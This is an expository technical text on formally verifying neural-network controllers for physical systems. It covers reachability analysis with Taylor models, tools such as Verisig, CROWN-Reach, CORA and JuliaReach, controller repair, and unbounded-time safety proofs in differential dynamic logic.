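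### Enclosing the plant's motion

Once the commands are bounded, the tool computes the states the plant can reach during one period. If the differential equations are linear, the states at the start and end of a short step have explicit formulas. The tool joins these two sets with straight lines and enlarges the result to cover the curvature of the true paths. Jiang gives a bound for this enlargement. For Henzinger's thermostat with the heater off at 20 degrees, the bound is about 0.001 degrees for a step of 0.1 time units.

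Nonlinear plants usually call for Taylor models. As Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, define it, a Taylor model of a function f is a polynomial p together with an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the domain. One can calculate with Taylor models much as with numbers. The sum of (p₁, I₁) and (p₂, I₂) is (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂). The product has the polynomial p₁p₂ and the interval

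Int(p₁)I₂ + Int(p₂)I₁ + I₁I₂

where Int(p) is an interval that bounds p over the domain. The variables of the polynomial are the initial state and time, so every quantity remains tied to the starting point of the run.

To enclose the solution of a differential equation, tools rewrite it as an integral, put in a guess for the solution, integrate, and put the result back in. This is Picard iteration. The lead car of the benchmark shows how it works. Without air drag, its acceleration obeys ȧ = −2a + 2a_c, with a = 0 at the start and the command a_c = −2. The first guess is a = 0. Integrating once gives −4t, and integrating again with this new guess gives the polynomial

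p(t) = −4t + 4t²

The tool must then bound the error in p over the 0.1-second period. It tries a remainder, say ±0.004, and runs p plus this remainder through the integral again. The output differs from p by between −0.0035 and 0.0008, which lies inside the ±0.004 remainder. By a fixed-point theorem, the true solution must then lie within this smaller band around p. If the range had not fit inside the remainder, the tool would have tried a wider one. At t = 0.1, p gives −0.36 and the exact acceleration is −0.3625, a difference of −0.0025, which is within the band.

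Simple boxes perform badly here because of the wrapping effect. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. If each new box is rotated and enclosed in the same way, then after eight turns the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Jiang notes that shorter time steps do not eliminate this error, since rotation and shearing cause it at any step size. Iraky and Sogokon (2026) explain in *TERA* that Taylor models suffer much less because the polynomial can describe a tilted or curved set directly and only the remainder needs a box. Their tool enclosed the reachable states of a seven-variable chemical reaction network over 20 time units in 13 seconds.

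The remainders still accumulate from step to step. One remedy, shrink wrapping, enlarges the polynomial part slightly to absorb the interval, so the next step can start with no remainder.

### When the plant changes mode

Switching causes no difficulty when the controller runs at fixed times, because the whole reachable set jumps at the same moment. Mode changes in the plant are harder to handle, because different trajectories reach the guard at different times.

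In the thermostat, the heater can first come on at any time between about 0.51 and 1.05. A tool that works in steps of 0.1 finds six steps during which switching is possible. For each step, it intersects the enclosure with the guard and applies the reset to get a new starting set for mode On. Each of these sets later reaches the other guard over a range of times and produces several more.

Jiang warns that the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of jumps. Tools therefore merge them, often into a single set after each jump. This keeps the analysis tractable, but it again loses the link between the room's temperature and when the heater came on. A colder room means the heater came on later, yet the merged box also includes states where the room is cold even though the heater came on early.

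Intersecting a Taylor model with a guard needs care because the result is generally not a polynomial set. Le and colleagues mention the usual solution, domain contraction, which narrows the ranges of the initial state and of time to values that could satisfy the guard and keeps the polynomial as it is. Iraky and Sogokon use guard intersections of this sort to follow a ball that starts about five metres up and bounces for five seconds.

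### Verisig and what replaced it

When researchers first tried to verify neural controllers in closed loop, good tools for hybrid automata already existed, but they could not read a neural network. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to turn the network into something these tools accept. The sigmoid σ satisfies a simple differential equation. For a fixed input x, define g(t) = σ(tx). Then

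g′ = x g (1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2

and at t = 1 the solution equals σ(x). For x = 2, for example, g starts at 0.5 and arrives at about 0.88, which is σ(2).

Each layer then becomes a mode of a hybrid automaton, and in that mode all the layer's neurons follow their equations for one unit of artificial time. The jump to the next mode computes the next layer's weighted sums, resets every g to 1/2 and restarts the clock. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus a clock and the output. Ivanov and colleagues joined this automaton to the plant's and analyzed the combination with Flow*, an existing tool based on Taylor models.

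They tested this on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and it was required to reach the top with a reward of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. The network's output varies greatly with position, so they had to split this range into 13 pieces. Twelve passed, taking 8 to 24 minutes each and about three hours in total. The slowest were near the two ends of the range, where the car can hit its position limit and the analysis has to branch. The piece from −0.6 to −0.59 failed, and a simulation from −0.6 earned a reward of only 88, confirming that the controller does not meet the requirement from that position. A second study, of a quadrotor with six state variables, took about seven and a half hours over 16 pieces.

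Representing the network as differential equations takes a lot of computation because Flow* has to integrate an equation for every neuron at every control step. It also requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. Verisig 2.0 improved the Taylor models, and POLAR replaced the network's differential equations with a polynomial enclosure computed layer by layer. More recent tools use CROWN for the network and keep Taylor models for the plant.

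Ivanov's original idea of treating a computation as a dynamical system is still useful where no ready-made bound exists. Le and colleagues, including Ivanov, apply it to controllers that choose each command by running a few rounds of gradient descent. They treat each round as a step of a digital system inside the physical one. Their cart with a balancing pole receives ten commands a second, and each command takes eight rounds to compute, so five seconds of motion involve 400 digital steps.

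### CROWN and Taylor models on a graphics processor

Standard CROWN takes a box as its input, which is a weak point in tools that combine it with Taylor models. Shen and Chou observe that earlier tools of this type, POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically converted the Taylor model into intervals before bounding the network. As in the two-neuron example, this conversion discards dependencies that the Taylor model had preserved.

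DiffReach keeps track of how both the state and the controller's command depend on the initial state. It writes the state as c + Az + I, where z contains the initial-state variables and time, and I is the remainder interval. It then applies CROWN to an extended network that takes z and the remainder as inputs, computes the state from them, and then computes the command. The resulting bounds on the command are therefore also functions of z. DiffReach forces the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, which makes the result a single linear function plus an interval. This is also a Taylor model, so the plant step can use it directly.

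To suit the hardware, DiffReach restricts the polynomials to linear terms, optionally with one kind of quadratic term that involves time. Every set then takes the same amount of memory, and the processor can handle many at once. However, most of the curvature ends up in the remainder.

On one consumer graphics card, the tool took 0.14 seconds to bound the states that a single quadrotor, with 12 state variables, could reach in two seconds of flight. A swarm of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, took 0.20 seconds. The swarm's position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. Simulation misses some reachable states, so the true excess is smaller. The bounds for a robot arm with ten joints were looser, at 1.8 to 2 times the simulated spread. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced this to about 1.5 times but increased the computation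 time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

Long horizons remain difficult. For a quadrotor under a neural controller, the computed reachable set typically had 1.9 times the volume of the simulated one over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. The second figure excludes the 42% of long runs in which the enclosure became infinitely large. Splitting the three attitude angles into eight pieces lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%. Shen and Chou also name contact and mode switching as open problems for their method, so its speed so far applies only to smooth motion.

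### Working backwards, and controllers with memory

Reachability can also be computed backward, by finding the states from which the system can reach the unsafe set. These states form the backward reachable set, which Bak and Tran used to find the failures of ACAS Xu. Suppose that in the two-neuron example the states from 0.4 to 0.5 are unsafe. Since x⁺ = 0.5x, the states that lead there in one step are those from 0.8 to 1. With the relaxed bounds, 0.5x ± 0.25, the backward set grows to cover 0.3 to 1. If no initial state lies in this larger set, the system is safe for that step. A state inside it might still be harmless, as 0.5 is here, since its actual next state is 0.25.

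Zhang and Xu (2026) compute reachable sets both forward and backward for recurrent networks in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network feeds part of its activity into its next step, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. The analysis then has to track this memory along with the plant's state and preserve the relationship between them.

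One method uses hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with some factors that can only be −1 or 1 and with linear equations between the factors. Each two-valued factor selects one side of a ReLU's bend, so a set with n of them can represent up to 2^n convex pieces. The method uses these sets to build the set of all pairs (x₁, x_t), where x₁ is a first state and x_t is the state that follows from it at step t. To find the states reachable at step t, it restricts x₁ to the initial set and takes the resulting values of x_t. To find the first states that lead to the unsafe set at step t, it restricts x_t to the unsafe set and takes the resulting values of x₁.

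Every neuron whose input range includes zero adds a two-valued factor at every step, and each factor makes the optimisation problems used to check the final sets much harder to solve. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of these factors. Their method represents the neurons with the largest relaxation error exactly and relaxes the others. It measures this error as the area of the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line.

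They recommend the forward direction for a first check because it starts from the initial set, which is usually much smaller than the whole state space that a backward analysis must start from. The backward direction is more useful after a check fails, because an exact backward set contains precisely the initial states that lead to harm.

Zhang and Xu demonstrate the method on a small system of two carts joined by springs, with a four-unit recurrent network as the model of the carts and an eight-unit one as the controller. By the fifth time step, nine neurons needed two-valued factors, few enough to compute the reachable sets exactly. They give no running times, so it is hard to judge how far the method would scale. The sets are exact for the network that models the carts, so a proof about the carts themselves would also need a bound on the model's error.

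## Reading the verdict and repairing a controller that fails

Once a tool has computed the reachable set, it reports the requirement as "verified", "falsified" (at least one run breaks it) or "unknown". If the result is "verified", engineers can move on to what happens after the deadline. Otherwise, they have to work out whether the problem lies in the controller, the requirement or the analysis.

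### What counts as a falsification

Falsifying a requirement takes one concrete run that breaks it, not just an overlap between the over-approximation and the unsafe set. Tools usually search for such a run by simulating from random points or from the corners of the initial set. But simulations round numbers, so a run that barely crosses the boundary in simulation may not cross it in the exact model. CORA and JuliaReach therefore recompute the apparent violation with sets, starting from a single point. The enclosure of a single run stays thin, and if all of it lies outside the safe set at some moment, the violation is certain.

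The next step is to find out why the run failed, since the requirement may be impossible to meet from that starting state. In the airplane problem of the ARCH competition, the aircraft may drift at most 1 unit sideways in two seconds. In JuliaReach's run, which started at the highest allowed value of every variable, it broke this limit within 0.7 seconds. According to the model's equations, the aircraft starts with a sideways speed of about 1.27 units per second, so it would have crossed the limit after 0.79 seconds without any control forces, and the network made it cross sooner. The fault is in the network, because a constant sideways force of about 0.8 times the aircraft's weight would have stopped the aircraft in time, and the benchmark doesn't restrict the forces.

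Some falsifiers search on a learned model of the plant because nobody has the plant's equations or because real experiments are slow. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes such a method and requires checking every counterexample on the real system, since the model may fail where the system does not.

### The competition results

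Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on the 12 problems of the 2026 competition. The table shows some results for the three that model sample-and-hold control.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
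| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown, 9.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no result | unknown, 7.5 s |

No tool is best on every problem. CORA verified the quadrotor about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which had to cut the initial set into 1,024 pieces, but CORA could not reach a verdict on the double pendulum. Run times also depend on the programming language and how well each team tuned its tool to each problem, and the organisers say they do not intend a ranking.

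The 2026 verdicts are essentially the same as those from 2025. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already found only one more verified instance than in 2024. The tools mostly improved in speed in 2026. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers are also small by machine-learning standards, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Researchers can analyse much larger networks in isolation, so the difficulty comes largely from the feedback loop between the controller and the physical system.

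### Working out what "unknown" means

CORA's "unknown" on the double pendulum came from a loose bound rather than a real fault, since two other tools proved the same requirement after splitting the initial set (CROWN-Reach into 225 pieces, JuliaReach into 72). The verdict can also depend on the tool's settings. CORA left the airplane and attitude-control problems open in *Closing the Loop* but settled them in the competition, where its developers had tuned its parameters for every problem.

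Spacecraft docking is harder to judge. A small spacecraft approaches another one, and its speed must stay below a limit that shrinks as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

in metres per second and metres. CORA's simulations look stable, but its reachable set grows out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the form of the requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The initial set makes it harder still. At its nearest corner the spacecraft is 99 m away and may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, while the limit there is 0.403 m/s. One second of full thrust along one axis changes the velocity by 0.083 m/s, so a bound on the thrust that is off by a tenth can use up the whole margin.

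Kresse and colleagues simulated the competition's docking network 1,000 times from an initial region somewhat larger than the competition's and saw no violation. When they started the runs from a circle of radius 130 m around the dock, 4.8% were unsafe. The network may well be safe on the competition's initial set, but it is not safe everywhere nearby.

### Splitting, tightening and shrinking

Splitting the initial set is usually the first thing to try, because it changes neither the controller nor the claim. It also shows which parts of the set pass and which don't. In Shen and Chou's tests on a graphics processor, splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the volume of a reachable set from 92 to 28, while the computation took about twice as long. Twenty rounds of gradient-based refinement, which tightens the result by numerical optimisation, reduced the volume to 18 but took about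 50 times as long as the original analysis.

When there are too many variables to split, a team can switch to a tighter bounding method, which takes more computation per piece.

Another option is to verify the controller for a smaller set of initial states. CORA verified the cart-pole problem, in which a cart must balance a pole, only after its developers reduced the initial range of each variable to 40% of its original radius. The cart must start within 4 cm of the centre instead of 10 cm. With four variables, the smaller set has 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. JuliaReach can prove the quadrotor correct if each of the six ranges shrinks to a hundredth of its original size, which leaves one part in 10¹² of the volume. For docking, JuliaReach needed the initial speed range halved, which raises the smallest starting margin from 0.007 to about 0.2 m/s.

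Shrinking the set can be reasonable. For example, an earlier flight phase might slow a docking spacecraft before the network takes over. But the team then also has to prove that the system is guaranteed to start inside the smaller set. For the quadrotor, the smaller set allows an initial position error of 4 mm in each direction, which is hard to guarantee outdoors.

### Training with sets

Loose bounds come partly from the controller. If a network's output changes sharply between neighbouring states, a small set of states produces a wide range of commands, so the next step of the loop starts from a larger set of states. Engineers can therefore train a network to be easier to verify.

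Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build on a method for supervised learning from *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024). Ordinary reinforcement learning of this type trains two networks. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates the long-term reward of its actions. Wendl and colleagues replace each training state s with a small zonotope that contains every state within a distance ε of it, and push this set through the actor to get a set of commands. In the simpler version of their method, and for a single command, training changes the actor's weights to increase

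Q(s, c) − (η/ε) ln d

where c is the centre of the command set, d is its width, Q is the critic's estimate and η sets how much small sets matter. The first term rewards good driving, and the second penalises a controller that reacts very differently to nearly identical states.

For a linear controller u = −kx, if x is known to within ±ε, the commands span a width d = 2kε. Halving k lowers ln d by ln 2, so the penalty always favours a weaker response, and only the reward counteracts this. This is probably why the resulting controllers tend to be cautious. In one experiment, a quadrotor that moves only vertically reached its target height more slowly than with standard training.

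The competition includes a navigation problem to test the benefit of training with sets. A robot starts near (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and reach a goal around the origin after six seconds. One controller comes from standard training and the other from training with sets.

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 s | verified, 2.3 s |
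| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 s (640 pieces) | verified, 22 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 7.6 s |

The training uses zonotopes and was developed in CORA, but it helps other verifiers too. The gain is much larger in CORA, about 180-fold compared with sixfold in CROWN-Reach. The training also lets JuliaReach finish a proof that it otherwise cannot, and Wendl and colleagues report the same for a fourth tool, NNV, although that proof took more than half an hour.

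Across the benchmarks, set-trained controllers could be verified for disturbances up to nine times as large as those the other controllers could tolerate. One of the other methods was adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for the worst disturbance around each state and trains on that point. This made networks robust against the search used in training but did not improve the performance that the tools could guarantee. Set-based training uses an enclosure of the whole set, so it covers the worst point, which a search may miss.

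For the navigation robot, ten rounds of training took 2.4 seconds with standard training, 4.4 seconds with sets in the actor alone, and 12.4 seconds with sets in both networks. The added time is small compared with 400 seconds of verification. Training with sets does not prove anything, so the finished network must still be verified.

Shen and Chou apply the penalty to the whole closed loop instead of a single network output. They compute the reachable sets for a complete training run, add up their widths and penalise the logarithm of one plus this sum. Early in training the sets can become so large that the gradients are useless, so the runs start at one step and gradually get longer. The resulting models and controllers had much smaller reachable sets and only slightly worse accuracy.

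### Retraining on counterexamples

If a controller has a real fault, tighter analysis will not help. The obvious remedy, called counterexample-guided repair, is to repeatedly find a run that fails, add its states to the training data with better commands, retrain, and check again.

The loop is not guaranteed to end. Changing a weight to fix the output in one state also affects the output in many others, so each round may create new failures. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that the loop terminates for some simpler kinds of model and need not terminate in general, but leaves the question open for neural networks.

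*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) divides the initial states into regions and repairs the controller for one failing region at a time. The algorithm tries random changes to the controller's weights and penalizes those that would spoil a region where the controller already succeeds. Verification afterwards shows which regions are safe.

### Repairing a controller cell by cell

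Kresse and colleagues repair a controller without retraining it. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that give one fixed command for each cell of a grid over the state space. They use circuits of small lookup tables, which they can train by gradient descent like a neural network. For car-following, a cell covers about 2.5 m of gap and 5 m/s of relative speed. Since the command within a cell is constant, the verifier doesn't have to bound a network's output, and a repair can change one cell without changing the others.

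The repair starts where the reachability analysis fails. In the car-following problem, the lead car holds a constant speed, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and the cars can change their relative speed by up to 100 m/s². That is about twelve times the deceleration of an emergency stop, so the results are evidence about the algorithm and not about any real car. Suppose the gap is 2.5 m, the cars are closing at 20 m/s, and the controller does nothing. After one step the gap is 0.5 m, but full braking would still need 2 m, so no new command for that state can prevent a collision.

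ReachECO therefore goes back one step, to the gap of 2.5 m, and looks for a command that stays safe for two steps. Full braking works. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 1 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, and after another 0.1 seconds the gap is 0.5 m and the cars are no longer closing. If this search had failed, the algorithm would have gone back another step and looked for a command that stays safe for three. The algorithm works with boxes of states, so it counts a command as safe only if every box the command can lead to also has a safe command.

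Different failures may call for different commands in the same cell. ReachECO stores all the safe continuations it finds and passes them to a constraint solver, which selects one command per cell so that every failure has a remedy, and tries to stay close to the original controller. The repaired controller is

π′(x) = π(x) + Σ g_q(x) Δ_q

where π is the original controller, g_q(x) is 1 if the state x lies in the repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. Outside the repaired cells, the output is identical bit for bit.

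This alone does not preserve safety, because a new command in one cell can send the car into states it never visited before, where the old commands may be bad. ReachECO therefore repeats the reachability analysis from the first step that the change could affect, and repairs again if necessary. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model, though the procedure may also end with "unknown".

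Five circuits were trained for car-following. Before repair, between 12% and 33% of simulated runs ended in a collision. After repair, none did, and the analysis certified all five circuits as safe for an unlimited time because the reachable set had stopped growing. The table compares ReachECO with other repairs for starting gaps of up to 100 m. Commands range from −1 to 1, and the "losing set" contains the states from which a collision is unavoidable.

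| Repair | Controller | Certified | Time | States with a changed command | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO, losing set known | circuit | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| ReachECO, losing set unknown | circuit | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Retraining on failures, losing set known | circuit | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Retraining on failures, losing set known | ReLU network | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
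| Local patch network, losing set known | ReLU network | no | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| Further reinforcement learning, losing set unknown | ReLU network | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Retraining a circuit changed nearly every command, even though the training data included 100,000 safe examples of the old behaviour. ReachECO's advantage over the retrained ReLU network is mainly speed. The mean change is the same for both, and the share of changed states counts differences as small as a millionth. The ReLU network was also safer before repair, so it needed less of it. The local patch made the smallest change, but the available verifier could not handle the patched network.

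ReachECO also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking. The proofs cover a larger initial set than the competition's and run all the way to the dock, which takes more than 850 control steps. The repairs took between 15 and 65 minutes. One controller needed no changes, one needed changes to 5 cells, and the third needed changes to 3,309, less than a thousandth of a percent of the grid. The competition's own docking network remains unverified because it is an ordinary neural network, and the method doesn't apply to those. A team that can still choose the type of controller may get further by picking one that is easy to verify than by waiting for better tools.

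In a third test, a car had to steer around two obstacles. It did so in all 1,000 simulated runs, yet the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and certified the result. Some of those cells lie where the simulated car almost never went. They may contain a rare fault that the simulations missed, or the bounds may have been too loose and the original controller safe. Because the change is so small, it hardly matters for certification which explanation is right, but an engineer still can't tell how good the training was.

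The three test problems have at most four state variables, and the search slows down when a fatal command comes many steps before the crash. For car-following with starting gaps of up to 30 m, a version that recorded losing states as it found them took 29 seconds on average, while one that did not took 163 seconds. Any repair also produces a new controller, so test results and proofs for the old one do not count as evidence for the new one until someone shows that they still apply.

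## Proving safety for unlimited time with differential dynamic logic

A "verified" result from a reachability tool covers only the period up to a fixed time limit, which is five seconds in the cruise control benchmark. Nobody knows in advance how long a car journey will last, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) points out that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the journey's length. Extending the time limit helps only a little, because the computed bounds loosen over time. Induction removes the need for a limit. If the system starts inside some set of states, and one control period can never take it out of that set, then no number of periods can.

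Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for writing and checking such proofs about systems that mix software with physics.

### Hybrid programs

In dL, the system is written as a hybrid program built from seven constructs. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) lists them as follows.

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e |
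| x := * | sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, including zero |

Familiar constructs can be built by combining these. "If Q then α, else β" is written (?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β). The program a := *; ?(−8 ≤ a ≤ 5) models an unpredictable driver who can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 5 m/s², since it allows any acceleration in that range.

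The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. Safety claims use [α]P. A run may follow a differential equation for any length of time and repeat a loop any number of times, so "after every run" includes every moment of the system's operation.

### A proof by induction

Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a deliberately simple car. It has a position p, the controller chooses its velocity v directly, and p must stay positive. The controller runs at least every T seconds. The two halves of the program are

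control: v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0)

plant: t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

and the claim is

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(control; plant)*] p > 0

The control half permits any velocity that would leave the car at a positive position after T seconds. If T is 0.5 and p is 10, the car may choose any velocity above −20. If it chooses −19, it could reach p = 0.5, where it may choose only velocities above −1.

The proof uses p > 0 as the invariant. It holds at the start by assumption. Suppose it holds at the beginning of some round. After t seconds, with t at most T, the car is at p + tv. If v is zero or positive, this is at least p, so it is positive. If v is negative, the car is furthest back at t = T, and the test in the control half ensures that its position then, p + Tv, is positive. So p > 0 holds throughout the round and at the start of the next one, and therefore for any number of rounds.

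This proof used the solution of the differential equation, p + tv. Many equations have no solution that anyone can write down, and for these dL has an induction principle that works on the equation directly. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, gives the example of a particle that circles the origin according to x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy, where the controller may choose any u ≤ 0. The particle starts at (1, 0) and must stay within distance 1 of the origin. The squared distance x² + y² changes at the rate

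2x(ux + y) + 2y(−x + uy) = 2u(x² + y²)

which is never positive, so the distance can't grow. No one had to solve the equations or know which u the controller picks.

KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for dL. It automates routine steps, such as solving simple differential equations and deciding arithmetic formulas, and the user supplies what it can't find, most importantly the invariant. Platzer argues that soundness is easier to achieve this way, because people only have to check a few elementary rules once, and anything derived from them is then correct.

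### A rule for following another car

The control half of the small example specifies which velocities are safe without choosing one. This makes it a control envelope, and the proof covers every controller that stays within it. Prebet and colleagues prove the safety of a realistic envelope for a car on a single motorway lane.

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b) metres. Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s and are 5 m long. The ego car can count on braking at 5 m/s², the lead car may brake at up to 8 m/s², and the ego car's controller runs at least every 0.5 seconds. If both brake as just described, the ego car stops after 62.5 m and the lead car after 39.06 m. Each position refers to the same point on its car, so the two positions must still be 5 m apart at the end. The gap between them must therefore exceed

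62.5 − 39.06 + 5 = 28.44 m

This gap is enough if the ego car brakes immediately. With any other acceleration a, it covers d = vT + aT²/2 metres before the controller runs again, and it then has to brake from the speed v + aT. The two distances add up to v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)d, so the car needs (1 + a/b)d metres more than if it had braked immediately.

| Command for the next 0.5 s | Distance d | Extra gap | Required gap |
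|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | – | – | 28.44 m |
| Coast | 12.5 m | 12.5 m | 40.94 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 13.125 m | 26.25 m | 54.69 m |

In one example of the induction step, the gap is just over 40.94 m, the ego car coasts, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². Half a second later, the ego car has moved 12.5 m and the lead car 11.5 m, so the gap is just over 39.94 m. The lead car has slowed to 21 m/s and would now stop after 27.56 m. Braking therefore requires a gap of 62.5 − 27.56 + 5 = 39.94 m, so the ego car can still stop in time.

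The last row agrees with the well-known Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* (Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues) uses the rule's formula, which gives 49.69 m between the bumpers for these numbers, or 54.69 m with the car length added. But the formula always assumes that the ego car accelerates until it reacts, so a guard based on it brakes at a gap of 50 m, where the envelope of Prebet and colleagues still lets the car coast.

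The cruise control benchmark instead requires a gap of 10 m plus the distance the ego car travels in 1.4 seconds. At 25 m/s this is 45 m, whatever the lead car is doing. An ego car travelling at that speed 45 m behind a stationary car meets the requirement but will still crash, because it needs 62.5 m to stop. The requirement is therefore not an invariant, and it is too weak to serve as the induction hypothesis by itself.

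The full model is more general than these numbers. The ego car's reaction time may vary from one round to the next as long as it stays below T, and its braking may at times exceed the guaranteed rate. The other car may change its acceleration at any time. All the quantities are symbols, so one proof covers every combination of car length, braking power and reaction time that satisfies a few basic constraints. The model excludes only starting states from which the ego car is not guaranteed to stop in time. KeYmaera X checks the main proof for a car ahead in about 15 seconds and 21,068 elementary steps.

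A second proof covers a car approaching from behind. Prebet and colleagues use a reference frame that moves at the speed limit V. In this frame, a car that accelerates to V comes to rest, so the argument about stopping distances applies again, with acceleration in place of braking. Each proof includes only one other car, so neither covers an ego car between two others, which may have to brake for one and accelerate for the other.

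### Deriving the monitor formula

An envelope is still a program with free choices in it, while a real controller is compiled code or a neural network. ModelPlex connects the two by turning the envelope into an arithmetic formula that compares the values before and after one control decision. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, start from the statement that some run of the program leads from the old values to the new ones. For the controller in the small example, with p⁺ and v⁺ as the new values, this is

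⟨v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0)⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺)

The proof rules of dL remove the program piece by piece. The free choice becomes "there is a v", and the test becomes a condition on that v:

there is a v with p + Tv > 0, p = p⁺ and v = v⁺

Since v must equal v⁺, it can be replaced, which leaves

p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ p = p⁺

The full formula also requires the clock to restart at zero. It contains no programs or differential equations, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. If the formula holds for a controller's decision, the envelope permits that decision and the safety proof applies to it. ModelPlex only has to analyze one round of the loop because the invariant covers repeated rounds.

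A car can evaluate this formula while driving and override a bad command, which is the usual purpose of ModelPlex.

### Proving that a network obeys the formula

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, uses the same formula before the system is in operation. It asks whether the network satisfies the formula in every state inside the invariant. For the small example this means

p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0

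where v⁺ is the network's output for the input p. The two-neuron controller from the reachability examples outputs −p when p is positive. With T = 0.5 the condition becomes p − 0.5p > 0, which is true for every positive p, so this network keeps the car at a positive position forever. If T is 1 the condition fails, because the car could arrive exactly at zero.

The check concerns one execution of the network, so it does not have to propagate an enclosure from one step of the loop to the next, and no error accumulates. This is enough because the formula comes from a proof about the whole loop, unlike the ACAS Xu property about intruders straight ahead.

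In the car-following example with three possible commands, both cars at 25 m/s and the numbers used above, the condition is easy to read:

- at gaps between 28.44 and 40.94 m, the network must brake
- between 40.94 and 54.69 m, it may brake or coast
- above 54.69 m, it may do anything

No condition applies to states below 28.44 m, because they lie outside the invariant and a safe controller never reaches them. The verifier must prove the corresponding conditions for all combinations of speeds at once.

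Teuber and colleagues make the argument rigorous by describing the network as a hybrid program, which they call its "nondeterministic mirror". The program picks arbitrary outputs, discards the run unless they equal what the network computes, and then applies them. If the network passes the check, every step of the mirror inside the invariant is also a step of the envelope. Their soundness theorem then implies that the loop remains safe for unlimited time when the network replaces the envelope. After retraining, engineers only have to repeat the check on the network, since the proof about the physics stays the same.

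### Curved conditions and linear verifiers

Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the conditions for a real car are polynomial. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and only in a fixed form that pairs a single input region with a list of unsafe output regions. The formulas from ModelPlex mix inputs and outputs in arbitrary combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which translates such a formula into many linear problems without losing precision.

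Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight pieces. In one problem from Teuber and colleagues, a car can brake at 100 m/s² relative to the car ahead, so at closing speed v it needs a gap of at least v²/200. For closing speeds from 50 to 100 m/s, a crude linear substitute is a gap of at least 12.5 m, which admits every state that meets the true condition and some that don't.

Next, Mosaic divides the input space into regions that do not overlap and collects all the unsafe outputs for each region. An ordinary expansion of the formula would list every combination of input and output regions separately, so the verifier would analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For one aircraft network, Mosaic reduced up to 39 trillion logically possible combinations to 19,000 problems.

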